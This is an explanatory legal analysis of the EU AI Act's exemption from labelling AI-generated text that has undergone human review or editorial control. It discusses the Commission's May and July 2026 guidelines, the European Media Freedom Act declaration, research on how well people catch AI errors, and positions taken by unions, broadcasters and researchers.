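A reporter who covers the council compares the AI draft with the minutes, phones the clerk, corrects a mistake and rewrites half the article. The article needs no label because her checks count as human review. The rewriting isn't required for the exemption, so if the draft had been accurate, she could have published it word for word after the same checks.

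Suppose a duty editor sees the headline of an AI-generated article in a queue and approves the article without opening it. The article needs a label, even if the draft was correct, because the editor had the authority to reject it but never used her judgement on it.

If a second AI system checks an AI-generated draft against the meeting's minutes and corrects the reported vote, and an editor then fixes the punctuation, the article needs a label. The European Commission gives a nearly identical case as an example of text that doesn't meet this condition.

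The result may seem perverse, since the second system has made the article accurate, and AI reviewers can be quite good. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how much time an editor would lose to them. But the Act requires human review, however good the software is. The newspaper can still use the second system to flag doubtful passages for a reporter, whose own check against the minutes would then count as the review.

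**Altered by AI after approval.** The reporter corrects the draft and the editor approves it. The publishing system then uses AI to produce a shorter version for the newspaper's app, under the headline "Council closes pool". The app version needs a label because AI made a substantive change after the approval, which in this case reintroduced the error. The full article on the website remains exempt because the system did not change it.

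### How well people catch errors in AI text

The exemption makes sense only if people who review AI text usually find what is wrong with it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little research on how people check AI output in ordinary settings. In its survey of 1,503 US adults in May 2025, about 75% of those asked said they checked AI output at least some of the time. That figure is self-reported and does not measure how many mistakes people find.

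One experiment used a task fairly close to an editor's. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave 162 members of the US public AI-generated answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation that they were told came from a different AI system that had checked the answer.

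| What participants had to check with | Average time per answer | Correct judgements | Answers accepted as correct | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Explanation by a second AI | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. It shows why overall accuracy is misleading here. The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation accepted far too many answers, so they did well on the correct ones and badly on the wrong ones. They were also just as confident as the others. Part of the effect may come from the design, because the researchers had instructed the second AI to justify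 each answer. A more sceptical checker might do less harm. Still, the result is a reason to give editors the sources, not just another system's assurance that a draft is sound.

There is little evidence on working journalists. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two professional TV journalists used an AI tool to write scripts for six short news videos. An editor later found six major and eight minor errors. The AI tool had introduced four of the major and five of the minor errors, and the journalists did not notice them before filming. One script used a meaningless phrase about "training railings", which the journalist had kept because "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Most of the errors concerned style and clarity, such as empty dialogue. Neither journalist's third video needed edits, so they seem to have learned quickly once an editor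 pointed out the problems. These results come from only two people, which is far too few to generalise from.

Published newspapers provide a less direct test of how well human review works. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) includes a manual check of 100 articles that a detector had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written. At least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, appeared in 41% of the articles classified as AI-generated and 5% of those classified as human-written. These errors got past whatever checks the newspapers carried out. However, some of the articles may not have been reviewed at all, in which case their errors are not evidence that review fails.

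Results are more encouraging in medicine, where doctors routinely approve AI-drafted notes. According to *For the record*, a review of research on clinical documentation, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described treatment that nobody had given. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false passage, and the least experienced left it in. This is only one error, but it fits the Commission's insistence that reviewers have relevant knowledge.

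Even skilled translators can leave many faults in a machine translation. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators correcting specialised machine translations fixed 194 faulty passages, changed 33 unsuccessfully and left 131, more than a third, untouched. Experts in language technology did better, fixing 255 and leaving 68 untouched. Some of these faults may matter little to a reader, but the results are a warning to newspapers that rely on human review to exempt their translations from disclosure.

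Some errors are much harder to find than others. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, and *For the record* reports that human reviewers also find omissions difficult because they have to notice what is missing. A reviewer could check every sentence in a council report without noticing that it leaves out the opposition's amendment. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), which studied beginners writing audio descriptions of videos, most editors kept some subtle errors. One draft included a detail that the AI system had taken from the video's YouTube description. The editing screen did not show that description, so editors could not check the detail there. A newsroom would have the same problem if its system drafted from documents that the reviewer could not open.

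Good prose may also discourage editing. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that academics made substantially fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, mainly because of qualities of the text such as readability. When they didn't know an abstract's source, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI-written ones.

It is hard to say whether editors would do better or worse than the people in these studies. Editors know their subject, can phone a source and have a reputation to protect. The volunteers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had none of these advantages, but they knew they were looking for errors, had the necessary material in front of them, and nearly a third of the answers they saw were wrong. The researchers had to make the AI system produce those wrong answers, because its original ones had all been accurate. An editor who has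 read fifty sound drafts in a row has less reason to expect a mistake in the next. Experienced editors probably catch most plain factual errors when they have time and the sources at hand, but there is no good evidence on how many they catch during an ordinary shift.

### Review at volume

Checking takes time, which many publishers hope to save by using AI. The participants who used the full article needed about 46 seconds for each answer that they judged correctly. At that rate, an editor would need about 15 minutes to review an article with 20 factual claims, and 100 such articles a day would take some 25 hours. Editors may well be faster than volunteers, and they will not check every claim. Even so, a newsroom that produces hundreds of AI texts a day cannot plausibly say that two people review them all.

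The Reuters Institute article *From guidelines to architecture* draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics. In it, the head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll describes fatigue among reviewers, which led the site to limit how much AI-assisted output staff have to review. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who took part in the working groups for the Code, questions how the exemption will work in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she says.

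Doctors' handling of AI-drafted clinical notes suggests how people approve AI text in routine work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers 960 such notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. They may have read the notes they left unedited, and some drafts may have needed no correction. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which is difficult to explain by the quality of the drafts alone.

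### Control without reading every text

Publishers with a large automated output might therefore prefer to rely on desk-level editorial control. An editor would choose the sources, test the AI system, set rules for it, read a sample of the texts and keep the power to withdraw any of them. There are respectable arguments that this is enough. If control always meant examining each text, it would hardly differ from review, and the word "or" in the Act would be almost redundant. The European Commission also accepts an AI summary under the control of an editor-in-chief, and few editors-in-chief read every summary on their sites. It allows media companies to rely on their existing editorial processes, which normally involve much delegation.

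The arguments against are stronger. Under the Act, "the AI-generated content" itself must have undergone review or control, and an article that nobody opened has undergone neither. An editor who could have rejected the article but never used that power has not exercised control in practice. Her rules for the system are an editorial policy, which the Commission says is not enough by itself.

The same objection applies to general declarations. The European Media Freedom Act, another EU law, lets media companies declare to large online platforms that their AI-generated content is subject to human review or editorial control. The law firm Taylor Wessing argues that a company making this declaration is effectively also claiming the AI Act's exemption. That may be so, but a declaration about the company's general practice cannot establish that anyone considered a particular article.

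The word "or" still has a purpose on this stricter reading. An editor-in-chief can delegate control to desk editors, who need authority over the text but not specialist knowledge of its subject. Desk editors can rely on a reporter's fact-check, but they cannot approve a text without considering its substance.

Sampling has a sound statistical use. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, proposes auditing about 3/*q* texts of the same kind and finding no errors before skipping review, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping would be acceptable. If the acceptable rate is one faulty text in 100, this means 300 audits without an error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 texts would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a clean run is good evidence that the rate is lower. In the paper's trial, the AI system made no natural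 errors in 140 briefs.

The paper also suggests that reviewers miss errors when they trust a system too much. In its tests, where the reviewers appear to have been AI models, they corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line exposing it. All 16 errors they missed were in reviews where they hadn't looked. Human editors may behave differently, but they too need to open the source to catch errors by comparing a text with it.

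Even an excellent audit does not meet the legal condition, because the Act has no exception for AI systems with low error rates. Suppose a newspaper has AI write 400 local election reports from official results, and its editor verifies the data and reads 20 of the reports. Those 20 have had human review. The safer course is to label the other 380, which nobody read. The newspaper could argue that they are the same product made from the same verified data, but the AI system writes each report separately and can make a mistake in one that it didn't make in the others.

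## Editorial responsibility, the exemption's second condition

The Act requires someone to hold editorial responsibility for a text but does not define the term. In point 138 of its guidelines, the European Commission interprets it as "ultimate legal responsibility over the publication of the content", including responsibility for the human review or editorial control. The Commission's examples of who can hold this responsibility are an individual, an editorial board and a publishing company.

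### Who can hold it

At most newspapers, the publishing company will hold editorial responsibility. In the Commission's newspaper example, the editor-in-chief controls the text while the company holds editorial responsibility, so different parties can meet the two conditions. One person can also meet both, because the guidelines do not require a separate reviewer. The writer of a paid political newsletter who knows her subject, checks an AI draft against its sources and publishes it under her own name should therefore qualify for the exemption.

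The editorial board is an odd example of a holder of editorial responsibility, because the Act requires the holder to be a natural or legal person. At many newspapers, the board is a group of senior staff with no legal existence of its own, so it can direct the review but nobody can sue it. Such a newspaper would do better to treat the company as the holder.

Someone other than the deployer can hold editorial responsibility, since the Act requires only that "a" person hold it. This helps freelancers who use AI on their own account, who are probably deployers. If a newspaper reviews a freelancer's article and takes responsibility for publishing it, the freelancer should not have to disclose the use of AI.

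It is harder to say whom the condition excludes. General law makes someone liable for almost any published text, even if only the person who posted a defamatory sentence. If such liability were enough, nearly every text would meet the condition, and the legislature would have had little reason to write it. Point 140 suggests a narrower reading, because the Commission extends the concept to deployers outside the media "so long as they assume editorial responsibility". Under that wording, someone must have accepted responsibility. An anonymous website would not meet the condition, even if a court could eventually trace its owner. A newspaper would also weaken its case by disclaiming all responsibility for AI-assisted articles in its terms of use, though the guidelines do not discuss disclaimers.

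### The same term in EU media law

Article 2(8) of the *European Media Freedom Act* (EMFA, 2024) defines editorial responsibility as effective control over both the selection and the organisation of programmes or press publications, for the purpose of providing a media service. The EMFA definition applies "regardless of the existence of liability under national law", whereas the Commission's test under the AI Act depends on who is legally responsible for the content.

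At an ordinary newspaper, both tests lead to the same company. They can give different results when one organisation owns a publication and another runs it. Suppose a foundation owns a local news site and bears the legal liability for it, but an independent editorial company chooses and arranges every story. The editorial company has editorial responsibility under the EMFA, but under point 138 the foundation seems to have it.

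The European Commission does not say which test prevails in such a case. It acknowledges in point 140 that the two concepts may overlap, particularly where the deployer is also a media service provider. The EMFA uses that term for a person or company that provides a media service professionally and has editorial responsibility for its content. The Commission wants the AI Act's term interpreted in line with existing media law but also calls it a distinct concept. This makes little difference to the foundation's news site, because the exemption needs only one responsible party and each test identifies one.

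The last sentence of point 140 allows media companies to rely on their existing editorial processes for the whole exemption, including editorial responsibility. A newspaper that already knows who is responsible for its human-written articles can therefore use the same arrangement for AI-written ones. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), published in May, did not include the sentence about existing processes in the corresponding point.

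### Publishers outside the press

The EMFA covers only economic activities whose principal purpose is to provide programmes or press publications, and its recital 9 excludes corporate communication. The AI Act's exemption has no such limits. The table compares four of the Commission's examples of texts that qualify for the exemption. The last column is inferred from the EMFA's definition and recital 9.

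| Text | Who reviews or controls it | Who holds editorial responsibility | Media service under the EMFA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-manipulated newspaper article | The editor-in-chief | The company that publishes the newspaper | Yes |
| AI-manipulated academic blog | Internal peer reviewers | The research centre that manages the blog | Probably not |
| AI-generated public safety warning | A public official, who approves it before distribution | The civil protection agency | No |
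| AI-generated sustainability report on a listed company's website | Professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance | Not stated, but presumably the company | No |

The sustainability report is the least complete example because the Commission describes the reviewers but does not say who is responsible. The responsible party is presumably the company, since it issues the report in its own name. A compliance officer who checks the figures would not normally bear ultimate legal responsibility for publishing them.

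Organisations outside the press usually have no editorial procedures, so the voluntary Code treats them differently. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that all signatories commit to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility, but media service providers may apply their existing procedures. Bristows, a law firm, explains in *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that other deployers must set up review and control before publication and designate a responsible person or organisation. A research centre that signs the Code would therefore need to decide who is responsible for its blog before it publishes an AI-written post.

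Recital 11 of the EMFA describes online platforms as organising content, often by algorithm, without exercising editorial responsibility for it. It adds that some platforms now exercise editorial control over sections of their services and could be media service providers for those sections. A platform that uses AI to write its own news summaries is a deployer, so it must label them unless it has people review them and assumes responsibility for them.

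### The declaration to online platforms

Article 18 of the EMFA protects media companies when very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) moderate the companies' content. Before a platform suspends its service for a company's content or restricts the content's visibility for breaching the platform's terms, it must give the company its reasons and normally 24 hours to reply. This protection does not cover action against illegal content.

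To obtain it, a company must declare, among other things, that it is editorially independent and that it does not provide AI-generated content "without subjecting it to human review or editorial control". It must also declare either that regulation governs how it exercises editorial responsibility or that it follows a recognised self-regulatory or co-regulatory system for editorial standards.

Taylor Wessing argues that a company making the declaration is effectively claiming the AI Act's exemption. This argument works well for the first condition, where the wording is almost identical, but less well for the second. The declaration refers to editorial responsibility in the EMFA's sense, and a company can follow a press council's code without establishing who is legally responsible for a given text. The *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) also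 treat the two laws separately, as their guidance on AI content is "without prejudice" to Article 50 of the AI Act. A platform's acceptance of the declaration should therefore not bind the national authority that supervises the AI Act.

Before the Commission published either set of guidelines, Taylor Wessing also connected legal responsibility mainly with editorial control. It described responsibility for human review as often internal and procedural, and suggested that companies might use review for basic checks and reserve editorial control for cases where they wanted to claim full legal responsibility. That division is risky under point 138, because the responsible party must also answer for the review. A company that reviewed a text but did not accept legal responsibility for publishing it would have to label the text.

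The declaration can still help a publisher show that it meets this condition. The European Commission suggests that companies could add information about which roles review AI-generated content or take editorial responsibility for it. A platform should not reject a declaration that lacks this information. Platforms must publish the declarations, and should publish the additional information if the company agrees. A newspaper that named its managing editor would then have a public record that someone had taken editorial responsibility.

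But the declaration can also create a problem for publishers that comply with the AI Act by labelling unreviewed AI text, because it rules out unreviewed AI content even when labelled. A newspaper with an automated, clearly labelled feed of election results therefore cannot truthfully make the declaration. If it has already made one, the platform may invalidate it, and the newspaper would then lose the protection for its human-written articles too.

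Regulators, press councils and fact-checking organisations can report a suspected breach to the platform. Labels might prompt such reports, but they do not prove that nobody reviewed the text. *Who has to say it was AI?*, the Media and Journalism Research Center's project page, points out that some outlets will choose to label more than they have to.

### Naming the responsible party

Taylor Wessing left open whether the exemption requires public attribution. The European Commission has since recommended, in point 138, that the responsible party's identity and contact details be public and easy to find. A website can list them in its terms and conditions or other legal information, and a printed publication in its colophon, the notice that identifies the publisher. The May draft referred only to the legal or natural person. The July text also allows "the function with editorial responsibility",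 so "managing editor" with an email address appears to be enough.

The Act requires someone to hold editorial responsibility but does not mention publishing that person's identity. The European Commission's FAQ repeats the definition in point 138 but also omits the advice to name the person. According to MJRC, the law does not appear to require an outlet to name its responsible editor, and MJRC does not regard a missing name as a violation.

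MJRC's reading fits the Act better. The Commission's wording also supports it, since a person "must" hold ultimate legal responsibility but the details "should" be public. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because MJRC is writing about the name of an editor and the Commission accepts the name of a company. An outlet that identifies its publisher but no editor is therefore following the guidelines.

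The disagreement matters for an outlet that identifies nobody as editorially responsible. The omission probably does not breach the AI Act by itself, but the outlet would find it difficult to show that anyone had assumed responsibility. A national authority that follows the guidelines would have good reason to ask whether anyone had.

Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* advises that the person who reviewed the text must be identifiable, which a newspaper could achieve through its internal records. According to Orrick, the first draft of the Code would have required such records, including the reviewer's name and the date of approval. Neither would require a newspaper to tell readers who checked an article.

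Much of this debate has little practical importance for established media because of other laws. Article 6(1) of the EMFA requires media service providers to give their audiences easy access to their legal names, contact details and information about their owners. It does not require an editor's name, but some national laws do. In Germany, section 18(2) of the Interstate Media Treaty requires journalistic websites to give the name and address of a responsible person, who must have full legal capacity and be open to criminal prosecution. French law requires every press publication to have a publication director and to tell readers who that person is. The director is normally the controlling owner or the publishing company's legal representative.

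These duties apply whether or not the publisher uses AI. Giving only a job title would satisfy the Commission's guidelines, but a German news site that did so would breach Germany's imprint rules.

### The nominal editor

The second condition may not by itself prevent a website from mass-producing AI articles, paying someone to appear in its imprint as the responsible editor, and publishing everything without labels. Point 138 concerns who is legally responsible, and a person can accept responsibility for articles she never reads.

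One of the Commission's examples of text that needs a label is a website's AI-generated articles on EU policy, posted without any deliberate human review or control. Naming an editor in the imprint would not exempt these articles. They would still fail the first condition, because taking responsibility for a text does not replace reviewing it. A very large daily output would suggest that one editor could not have reviewed it all, but this is only circumstantial evidence, because the site may have reviewers it does not name.

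The nominal editor might also fail the second condition. Her responsibility is hardly "ultimate" if the owner decides what to publish and she cannot stop it. She fails the EMFA's test more clearly, because she has no effective control over the selection of articles. An authority could use that test, since the Commission wants the AI Act's term read in line with media law. But if a registered company runs the site, the company can hold editorial responsibility itself and does not need a nominal editor. The second condition therefore excludes anonymous publishers more effectively than it excludes content farms with a company behind them.

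A publisher with real editors and bad intentions can meet both conditions. If its editors check each AI-written article and the company takes editorial responsibility for it, the publisher doesn't have to label the article, however selective or partisan its coverage. Because the company has taken responsibility, though, a person injured by the article at least has someone to sue.

The answer to the objection is much stronger in law than in practice, because a publisher claims the exemption by leaving out the label. The EMFA protects better against this kind of abuse. Its recital 53 addresses false declarations by media companies that systematically spread disinformation. The declarations are public, so fact-checkers can challenge them and platforms can reject them. The AI Act requires no declaration from a publisher that relies on the exemption, so fact-checkers have nothing comparable to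 challenge.

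## How the exemption was drafted and disputed

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, adopted on 21 April 2021, contained neither the text rule nor the exemption, so a newspaper could have published an entirely AI-written article without disclosing it. Among AI-generated content, Article 52 of the proposal, which became Article 50 in the final Act, required disclosure only for deepfakes in images, audio and video. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission: Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that this duty did not apply where using the AI system was necessary for exercising freedom of expression or freedom of the arts and sciences, subject to safeguards for other people's rights.

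### How text came into the Act

By April 2022, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache, wanted to go much further. In a press release on their draft report, the European Parliament (2022) singled out deepfakes that impersonate real people and editorial content written by AI, or "AI authors", for their "potential for deception". The negotiators wanted both types of system to meet transparency requirements and the conformity requirements for high-risk systems, which include rules on the data used to build them.

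The final Act requires disclosure of AI-written text but does not treat the systems that write it as high-risk. This moved much of the burden from technology companies to publishers, because the high-risk requirements fall mainly on a system's provider, while the disclosure rule binds its deployer, which in journalism is usually the newspaper.

Text needed its own rule because it did not count as a deepfake. The definition in Parliament's committee report of May 2023, reproduced in KEI's *New EU AI legislation*, covered "manipulated or synthetic audio, image or video content", so even a misleading AI-written article fell outside it. The final Act deals with text in a separate subparagraph, which applies whether or not the text would deceive anyone.

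The exemption was probably settled by December 2023. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to the member states' ambassadors, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. Negotiators then held five rounds of talks, the last from 6 to 8 December 2023, and agreed on all political issues. In January 2024 they aligned the recitals with the articles "as agreed during the final trilogue", so the articles should already have contained the text rule and the exemption.

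The note does not record who proposed the exemption or why, so the legislature's reasons have to be inferred. It lists 14 main elements of the compromise, from biometric identification to fines, but the disclosure of AI-written text is not among them.

Parliament's concern about deception explains the disclosure duty better than the exemption. An editor's fact-check does not stop readers from wrongly believing that a person wrote the article. The exemption makes more sense if the legislature was mainly worried about text that nobody had checked or would take responsibility for. Later disputes stem partly from this ambiguity about the rule's purpose. People who think readers have a right to know where a text came from will find the exemption too generous, while those who care mainly about accountability will see little reason to label edited journalism.

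### The guidelines of May and July 2026

The Act left the terms of the exemption undefined, so the next argument was about the Commission's guidelines. Stakeholders could comment on the draft from 8 May until 3 June, according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026). The table compares the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* with the final version of 20 July.

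| Subject | May draft | July version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of public interest | Includes developments "with potentially important public implications" | Includes developments that may be a relevant subject of public debate; adds politics, public security and finance | Wider duty |
| Entertainment | Expressly outside the rule | No general exclusion | Wider duty, or at least a less certain limit |
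| Very short texts | Not mentioned | Outside the rule if they convey no material knowledge, opinions or facts | Narrower duty |
| Private individuals | Cannot claim the personal-use exclusion for text that meets the rule's conditions | No such statement | Narrower duty |
| Human review | Fact-checking mentioned only under editorial control | Fact-checking is the minimum | Stricter exemption |
| Automated review | Ruled out through an example | Ruled out expressly | Clearer, with little change |
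| AI changes after sign-off | Not mentioned | Substantive changes void the exemption | Stricter exemption |
| Editorial control | Authority to approve, alter or reject the substance | Same definition | Unchanged |
| Naming the responsible party | Name the legal or natural person | Naming a function is also enough | Looser recommendation |
| Existing media standards | Deployers "may also rely" on them | Deployers may use them to demonstrate compliance; media companies may rely on existing processes | Easier to claim the exemption |

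The change to public interest lowers the threshold for some cultural and scientific stories. An AI-written review of a controversial film hardly has "important public implications", but people may well debate the film, so the review is more likely to need a label under the July wording if nobody has checked it. The Commission also removed two statements that its list of topics was not exhaustive. This matters little, because the list is still very broad and the Commission still says that matters of public interest can change over time.

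The draft guidelines excluded text with "an entirely distinct objective", such as entertainment. The publisher of an AI-written satirical column could have relied on that sentence, but the July guidelines no longer contain it.

The revision helped private individuals more than newsrooms. Under a footnote in the draft, people could not claim the exclusion for personal, non-professional use if their text met the conditions of the text rule. A resident who used AI to write a public post about the mayor's budget would have had to disclose the AI use, even with no professional interest in the budget. The July version omits the footnote. This is probably the largest reduction in the number of people the rule affects, though it does not help newspapers.

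The July text is stricter for organisations that rely on human review. The European Commission's May draft required a reviewer to examine the substance of the content but mentioned fact-checking only as one of the grounds on which an editor might reject a text. A reviewer could have argued that assessing a text's reasoning and balance was enough, which is no longer possible under the July text. The reviewer now needs relevant "knowledge" where the draft said "competence", which may help people who know a subject but have no formal qualifications in it.

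Newspapers will more often rely on editorial control, whose definition did not change. The important addition for them is the rule on AI changes after sign-off. A newspaper that met the draft's conditions by having an editor approve each article must now also check what its publishing system does to the article after approval.

The Commission's draft allowed deployers to rely on professional standards "where relevant and appropriate" but did not explain what this would achieve. The July version lets deployers use those standards as evidence that they meet the exemption's conditions, and it directs organisations without an editorial tradition to the Code.

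This is not a general exemption for the press. If a newspaper's night desk has always published agency reports unread and now does the same with AI-generated reports, it is following an existing editorial process, but the European Commission also rejects cursory approval and makes no exception for media companies.

### The journalists' unions and the demand for records

In February 2026, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected to how the exemption was developing. Their letter, *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, was about Measure 5.3 in the first draft of the Code. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines.

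Under that measure, a publisher relying on the exemption would have needed internal procedures and records. The records would have had to identify the editor-in-chief, describe the organisational, technical and human measures for reviewing text before publication, and give the approval date and a reference to the final version. Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* describes the requirement as applying to any deployer that claimed the exemption, not only the press.

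The unions called this an "unacceptable formalisation and documentation obligation". They argued that law and press ethics already regulate editorial control, whatever tools journalists use. They also argued that editorial media's use of AI carries less risk than other organisations' use, because editorial media already accept responsibility for what they publish. Finally, they argued that if a publisher can use an exemption only by documenting its editorial process, the state gains an indirect way to supervise editorial decisions. The unions considered this hard to reconcile with the constitutional protection of the press in Sweden and Norway. They added that the measure would undermine the exemptions for journalism in data protection law, but did not explain how.

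The point about indirect supervision is the most persuasive. A date of approval reveals very little, but an authority that can demand the record can also ask whether the approval was genuine, and answering may require drafts, messages and notes. The point about press ethics is weaker because not every publisher follows an ethical code, and a code, like an editorial policy, does not show that anyone checked a particular article.

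As an alternative, the unions proposed a presumption that media outlets meeting the legal responsibility requirement also meet the editorial control requirement. They pointed to Article 18 of the EMFA, which already singles out a similar group of media companies.

Whether this fits the Act depends on whether the presumption can be rebutted. If an authority could rebut it with evidence that nobody had read an article, it would only set the burden of proof, and both conditions would still apply. If nobody could rebut it, legal responsibility alone would exempt a newspaper's text, although the Act also requires review or control. A content farm run by a registered company would also try to use the presumption, so its effect would depend heavily on who counted as editorial media.

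The unions got much of what they wanted in practice, though not the presumption they sought. The final Code lets media service providers apply their existing procedures, and the July guidelines take the same approach. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to this, since the Commission received comments from many organisations.

### The broadcasters' complaint was about deepfakes

On 17 June 2026, two weeks after the consultation closed, eight associations of broadcasters and advertising sales houses wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy. The signatories included the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public service broadcasters, and the Association of Commercial Television and Video on Demand Services in Europe (ACT). In their letter, ACT's *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026),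 they warned that the draft would lead to "excessive and unsustainable over-labelling".

The associations asked for a narrower definition of a deepfake. They argued that the draft treated merely "realistic" content as if it depicted something that exists, and that its test for deception should be based on the average viewer instead of the most easily misled one. They also objected to labels that stay on screen throughout a programme or reappear during a live broadcast, because the Act sets only the latest point at which a publisher must disclose the use of AI. They asked for proportionate and technically workable labelling standards.

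None of these requests concerned the text rule. The closest remark in the letter was that media companies already work under strict standards and human editorial responsibility. The letter is therefore not evidence that broadcasters opposed the disclosure of AI-written news.

Their focus on deepfakes makes sense because the Act's exemption for editorially reviewed text has no equivalent for deepfakes. A broadcaster must disclose an AI-generated reconstruction of a politician's speech if it counts as a deepfake, however carefully an editor has checked it. A broad definition of "deepfake" would therefore require broadcasters to label more of their material, whereas a well-edited newspaper can rely on the exemption even if "public interest" is defined broadly.

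The argument about over-labelling could still apply to text. "If warning messages become ubiquitous, people will stop noticing them," Sophia Wistehube, a lawyer at the EBU, said in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026). If publishers labelled every article produced with any use of AI, readers might ignore the label on the few that nobody had checked. This is a reason to keep the exemption but not to drop the rule, since a label used only on unreviewed text would be comparatively rare and would tell readers that nobody had reviewed it.

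The Commission partly conceded to the broadcasters on the timing of disclosure. The draft called for disclosure during a live broadcast "at later stages or persistently". The July version drops "persistently" and calls for further disclosure "where possible" if people may miss the beginning.

### Newspaper publishers and civil society

The European Federation of Journalists and three publishers' associations (the European Magazine Media Association, the European Newspaper Publishers Association and News Media Europe) have campaigned together on AI, but about payment rather than disclosure to readers. In Delano's *AI must not feed on human creativity without compensation*, they asked for rightsholders to receive due remuneration when AI companies use their work. The statement does not show whether its signatories support the disclosure rule, and journalists and publishers could easily disagree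 about it despite their common interest in payment.

Some civil society groups and researchers wanted more transparency, but not all of them asked for a narrower exemption. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, called for stronger standards in the Code, mainly for realistic synthetic media. Its position on deepfakes does not necessarily apply to edited newspaper articles.

In their submission on the Code, researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values and algorithms, suggested treating disclosure as a continuum. They mentioned a possible distinction between fully AI-generated content, partially AI-assisted work and content with little AI involvement. They based this partly on group interviews in which Dutch audience members wanted to know how AI influences their news.

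A graduated label would conflict with the logic of the exemption. The Act bases the duty to disclose on review and responsibility, whereas AlgoSoc's categories depend on how much of the work AI did. For example, an article that AI wrote entirely and an editor checked thoroughly is exempt under the Act but would be at the top of AlgoSoc's scale. AlgoSoc presented the scale as something news media could pioneer, so a newspaper could adopt it voluntarily without a change to the law.

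Piasecki and colleagues make the clearest case for a narrower exemption. They suggest always labelling AI-generated news, which would leave little of the exemption in place. A universal label would also spare publishers having to prove that an editor had read a text. The main objection is that carefully checked and unchecked articles would carry the same notice, so readers would learn where a text came from but not whether anyone had taken care over it.

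### Press freedom and the duty to disclose

A broader objection is that the state should not tell publishers what to say about how they produce journalism. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information without interference by public authorities. A state can restrict this freedom only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues an aim listed in the Convention, and is necessary in a democratic society. The EU is not a party to the Convention, but its own Charter of Fundamental Rights must give the corresponding right at least the same protection.

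The Nordic unions' argument can be put in terms of Article 10, although they did not base their letter on it. Choosing a drafting tool is part of how journalists work, and in *Jersild v Denmark* (1994) the European Court of Human Rights held that courts should not substitute their own views for those of the press on which reporting technique to use. A compulsory label partly does this, because it attaches an official notice to one technique and may lead readers to trust an article less even if it is accurate. The rule is also selective, since it requires a label on an accurate AI-written report that nobody reviewed but not on a careless and false report by a journalist.

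The objection is stronger because the rule is vague. A restriction must be clear enough for people to foresee what it requires, but the Act defines neither "manipulated" nor "editorial responsibility". The Commission's guidelines help, but they are not law. A small publisher that is unsure whether its review is enough to qualify for the exemption might label everything or avoid useful AI tools.

The exemption already protects edited journalism, and publishers of unreviewed text only have to add a short, truthful statement. This is a much smaller interference than the one in *Jersild*, where a court convicted a journalist over a broadcast interview. Disclosure can also support the public's right to receive information, which Article 10 protects too.

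This reply is a convincing defence of the duty itself, but less so of how an authority might check the exemption. An editor who has done everything properly may still have to prove it, and the best proof could be confidential. A reviewer's notes on a hospital story, for example, might include the phone number of a doctor who spoke anonymously. The newspaper could then avoid labelling the story only by risking exposure of its source. Supervisors can avoid much of this problem by accepting limited evidence and by being independent of government. In the German debate over who should supervise the Act, the private broadcasters' association APR, which also signed the June letter, welcomed leaving media questions to the state-independent media authorities, according to the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz.

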